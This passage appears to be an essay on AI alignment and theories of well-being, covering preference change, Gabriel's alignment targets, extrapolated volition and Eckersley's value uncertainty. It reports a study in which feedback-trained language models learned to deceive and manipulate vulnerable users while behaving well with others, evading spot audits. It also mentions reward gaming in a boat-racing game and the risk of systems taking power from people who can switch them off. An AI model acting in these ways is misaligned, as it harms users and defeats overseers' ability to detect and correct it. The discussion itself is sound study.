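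Judging everything by what people want at the start also has problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

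Heathwood's rule for the rock and roll party is to count only desires that a person still has when they come true. This is close to the rule that leads to Bob's conversion, and it is much more dangerous when used by a system that can change people's desires.

Making the system plan less far ahead solves only part of the problem. A system that plans one step ahead has no incentive to spend months changing Bob's opinions, but it has a strong incentive to show him clickbait, which gets a click now and loses his trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

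Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, including rules that defer to the person's present, original or final self. They find that each rule either encourages influence that people might object to or makes the system too cautious to be much use. One of their proposals lets the system act only if every self that the person could become would be at least as satisfied with the result as with inaction. In Bob's case, this rule would stop the system from acting at all. They find it somewhat reassuring that people help their friends without a theory of which self matters. That is reasonable, but friends don't usually try thousands of approaches and keep whichever gets the most approval, as an optimising system might.

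In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. A check of 50 random users' conversations could easily miss this, since there is about a 36 per cent chance that none of those users would be vulnerable.

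Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, so the experiment doesn't show how common such manipulation would be with real users. But it is strong evidence that people can approve of things that don't make them better off, on almost any theory of well-being. A hedonist, a list theorist and anyone who counts only informed desires can all agree that deceiving someone into approving need not do him any good.

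### Gabriel's six targets

One response is to aim at something better than behaviour or approval. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets. Gabriel wrote before today's chatbots, when a typical failure was a program that circled endlessly to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Most of the choices on his list are still open.

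| What the system follows | Theory of well-being it leans on | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A desire theory that takes requests literally | What to do if people ask for something they don't mean |
| Intentions | A desire theory | What to do if people mean to do something foolish or cruel |
| Revealed preferences | A desire theory that infers desires from choices | Which choices are mistakes, cravings or results of deprivation |
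| Informed preferences | An informed desire theory | What to do if well-informed people still want to hurt themselves or others |
| Interests | Usually an objective list | How to trade one good, or one person, against another |
| Values | None in particular | Whose moral beliefs to follow |

Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about interests, since most accept that health, education, shelter and good relationships are part of a good life or contribute to it. This is true, and it makes interests a sensible guide for many everyday decisions. But a hedonist may value education only because it leads to enjoyment, and would give it up if a machine could provide more enjoyment without it. A more powerful system is more likely to find cases like this, where theories of the good life conflict.

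Gabriel prefers values, because a moral principle can combine several of the other targets. Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do what they like unless they harm someone else. However, building a system that follows values raises the question of whose values it should follow. He doesn't think finding the true moral theory would settle this question, because reasonable people would still reject the theory.

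### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky developed a more ambitious version of informed preferences. According to the online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, the idea is to work out what people would want if they knew more facts, could consider more arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. For example, if a friend asks you for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the fridge, you bring the lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew what you know.

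The theory covers what is right as well as what is good for a person, but as an account of well-being it would be an informed desire theory. It implies that the desires heroin would create are no reason to take it, because what is right for you depends on your mind as it is now, not on what a drug would do to it. For the same reason, murder would still be wrong if you took a pill that made you want to murder people. The theory also allows for moral progress. Ancient Greeks who told a machine to maximise what they valued might have asked it for glorious deaths in battle, but they might not have wanted this after hearing more arguments.

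Somebody still has to decide which arguments count. A spinning pattern on a screen might change a person's mind by disrupting her brain, so the theory must, according to the encyclopedia entry, separate valid arguments from those that merely persuade. The entry also leaves open which parts of a person ought to control the others. Even when the arguments are good, the order in which a person hears them, such as the case for monastic life before the case for having children, might change what she ends up wanting.

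G. E. Moore's "open question" argument is another objection. A person can understand exactly what extrapolated volition is and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so "good" and "extrapolated volition" can't mean the same thing. The encyclopedia entry replies that they may be the same even if seeing this takes a lot of thought. This reply shows that the theory could be true, but we would need other arguments to believe it.

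In practice, nobody can carry out the extrapolation on a real mind. If an AI system told a farmer that he would give up beef after enough reflection, he would have to take its word for it. He couldn't easily tell whether this was a prediction or an attempt to persuade him, and Williams and Carroll's experiment would give him some reason to worry about persuasion.

### Asking people what matters to them

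A designer could instead interview people about what they find meaningful and train a system on their answers. Dan might say that he stopped smoking one summer so that he could play football with his son, a reason that a count of his cigarettes would not reveal. This approach treats meaning as part of a good life. It relies on Taylor's subjective account of meaning if the interviewer accepts every answer, and on Wolf's account if the interviewer rejects worthless purposes.

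Interviews don't settle how much comfort people should give up for meaning, or what to do with sincere answers from someone devoted to a violent cause. The results also depend on what people are asked. Most people in the nine-country survey would choose a happy life over a meaningful one, so a system that learned only from conversations about meaning would misrepresent what they want.

In *Positive Alignment*, published in May 2026, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues decline to choose one theory. Their group includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety with twentieth-century psychology, which mostly studied illness until positive psychologists began to ask what makes lives go well. A system can pass every safety check and still flatter people or waste their time. Laukkonen and colleagues want systems to stay safe and also actively support "flourishing",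 which they say covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

That sounds like an objective list, but they don't want to impose it. They worry about paternalism, especially from systems with hidden assumptions about how people should live, so they would let users and communities decide what a system should pursue. One person might want a system that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise it to hold her to her long-term goals. This is closer to Parfit's global desire theory, because it respects people's wishes about how their lives should go.

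The proposal seems a good way to respect adults who disagree about the good life, but it doesn't specify what to do when Alice authorises her assistant to refuse fast food and then withdraws her permission. Letting users choose also doesn't much help people who have learned to ask for very little, or who never change the default settings. Designers have to choose those defaults, so they can't avoid taking some view of what is good for people. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that avoiding harm, at least, is justifiable whatever values are at stake. But what counts as harm also depends on values. On several theories, a whipping that would harm most people does a willing masochist some good.

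### Should the machine be unsure?

Another option is to build the disagreement into the system. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making important decisions about human lives should not have a fixed objective function. He relies on results in population ethics, mainly by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, showing that several attractive judgements can't all be true.

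Consider four possible worlds, with everyone's well-being measured on a scale where any positive number means that life is worth living:

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 90 |
| Q | The same 1,000 people at 91, and another 1,000,000 at 1 |
| R | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| S | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

Q seems no worse than P, since the original people gain and the extra people have lives worth living. R seems at least as good as Q, because it is perfectly equal and a million people are better off. S is better than R, because everyone in it is better off. So S is better than P. But many people would also say that P, with its thousand wonderful lives, is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. That would make P at least as good as S, which contradicts the other three judgements.

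Value learning doesn't avoid this. If people teach a system by choosing between pairs of worlds, they may well make all four judgements. A system that ranks every world from best to worst then has to reject at least one of those judgements.

Eckersley proposes that the system should be uncertain instead. It could leave some comparisons open, but it would need at least two, because any three of the judgements rule out the fourth. Or it could give each judgement a probability of being wrong. At least one of the four must be wrong, so those probabilities add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/4. In general, if n judgements form a cycle like this, the system must give at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong.

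A total utilitarian will answer that uncertainty is unnecessary because S is better than P. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build this answer into a machine while people disagree so much about it. That seems right for a public system, but an uncertain system still has to decide what to do. It could do nothing, choose at random or ask for human supervision, and he admits none of these is ideal. Doing nothing can be as harmful as acting if the system allocates hospital beds.

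A system that is uncertain about values can also end up with an ordinary fixed objective. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that only pleasure matters and 40 per cent sure that only meaning does. If it maximises the average, it will pursue 0.6 × pleasure + 0.4 × meaning, as if someone had fixed the weights in advance. Eckersley suggests a better approach, in which the system acts only when one option is more likely to be best by a clear margin, and otherwise asks. Someone then has to choose the margin, but people make the hardest decisions.

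Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives won't try to take power away from people, unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception may be very large, because anyone who can switch the system off threatens its ability to promote pleasure, meaning or almost anything else.

### Settling the matter by a fair procedure

Gabriel thinks that because people disagree about morality, we should look for a fair way to choose principles. Otherwise some people will impose their values on everyone else. He considers three methods.

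One approach is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate, since one person may support them because life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering. But the most widely accepted rights mostly prohibit things, such as torture, and don't determine which goals a system should pursue. Agreement can also be shallow. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but very different interpretations of them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa or from South and Central America.

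Another method is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people imagine choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI systems to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that AI do the most for the people who are worst off. However, Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximising average utility, so people may disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil. Helping the worst off also requires a way to identify them, and different countries count as worst off depending on whether we measure satisfaction with life or a sense of purpose.

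The remaining method is to vote. Voting gives a decision legitimacy because people have endorsed the result, rather than only having reason to endorse it. But the voters first need a voting rule, and they may disagree about that too. Young children and animals can't vote, though their lives can go well or badly. A majority can also vote to harm a minority. Gabriel adds that people in the past accepted serious injustices, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to what people believe now.

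Even a perfectly fair vote could choose the wrong theory and make everyone's life worse, as a hedonist might object. But an official who imposed hedonism without a vote could also be wrong, and would be harder to remove. Fairness is therefore a good reason to let people decide, though it doesn't make their decision correct.

A fair procedure also depends on people being able to make up their own minds. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants should follow principles that result from fair deliberation across society. They also think people may consult these assistants when choosing their life goals. If an assistant has learned to win approval, it may influence what people want before they vote on it.
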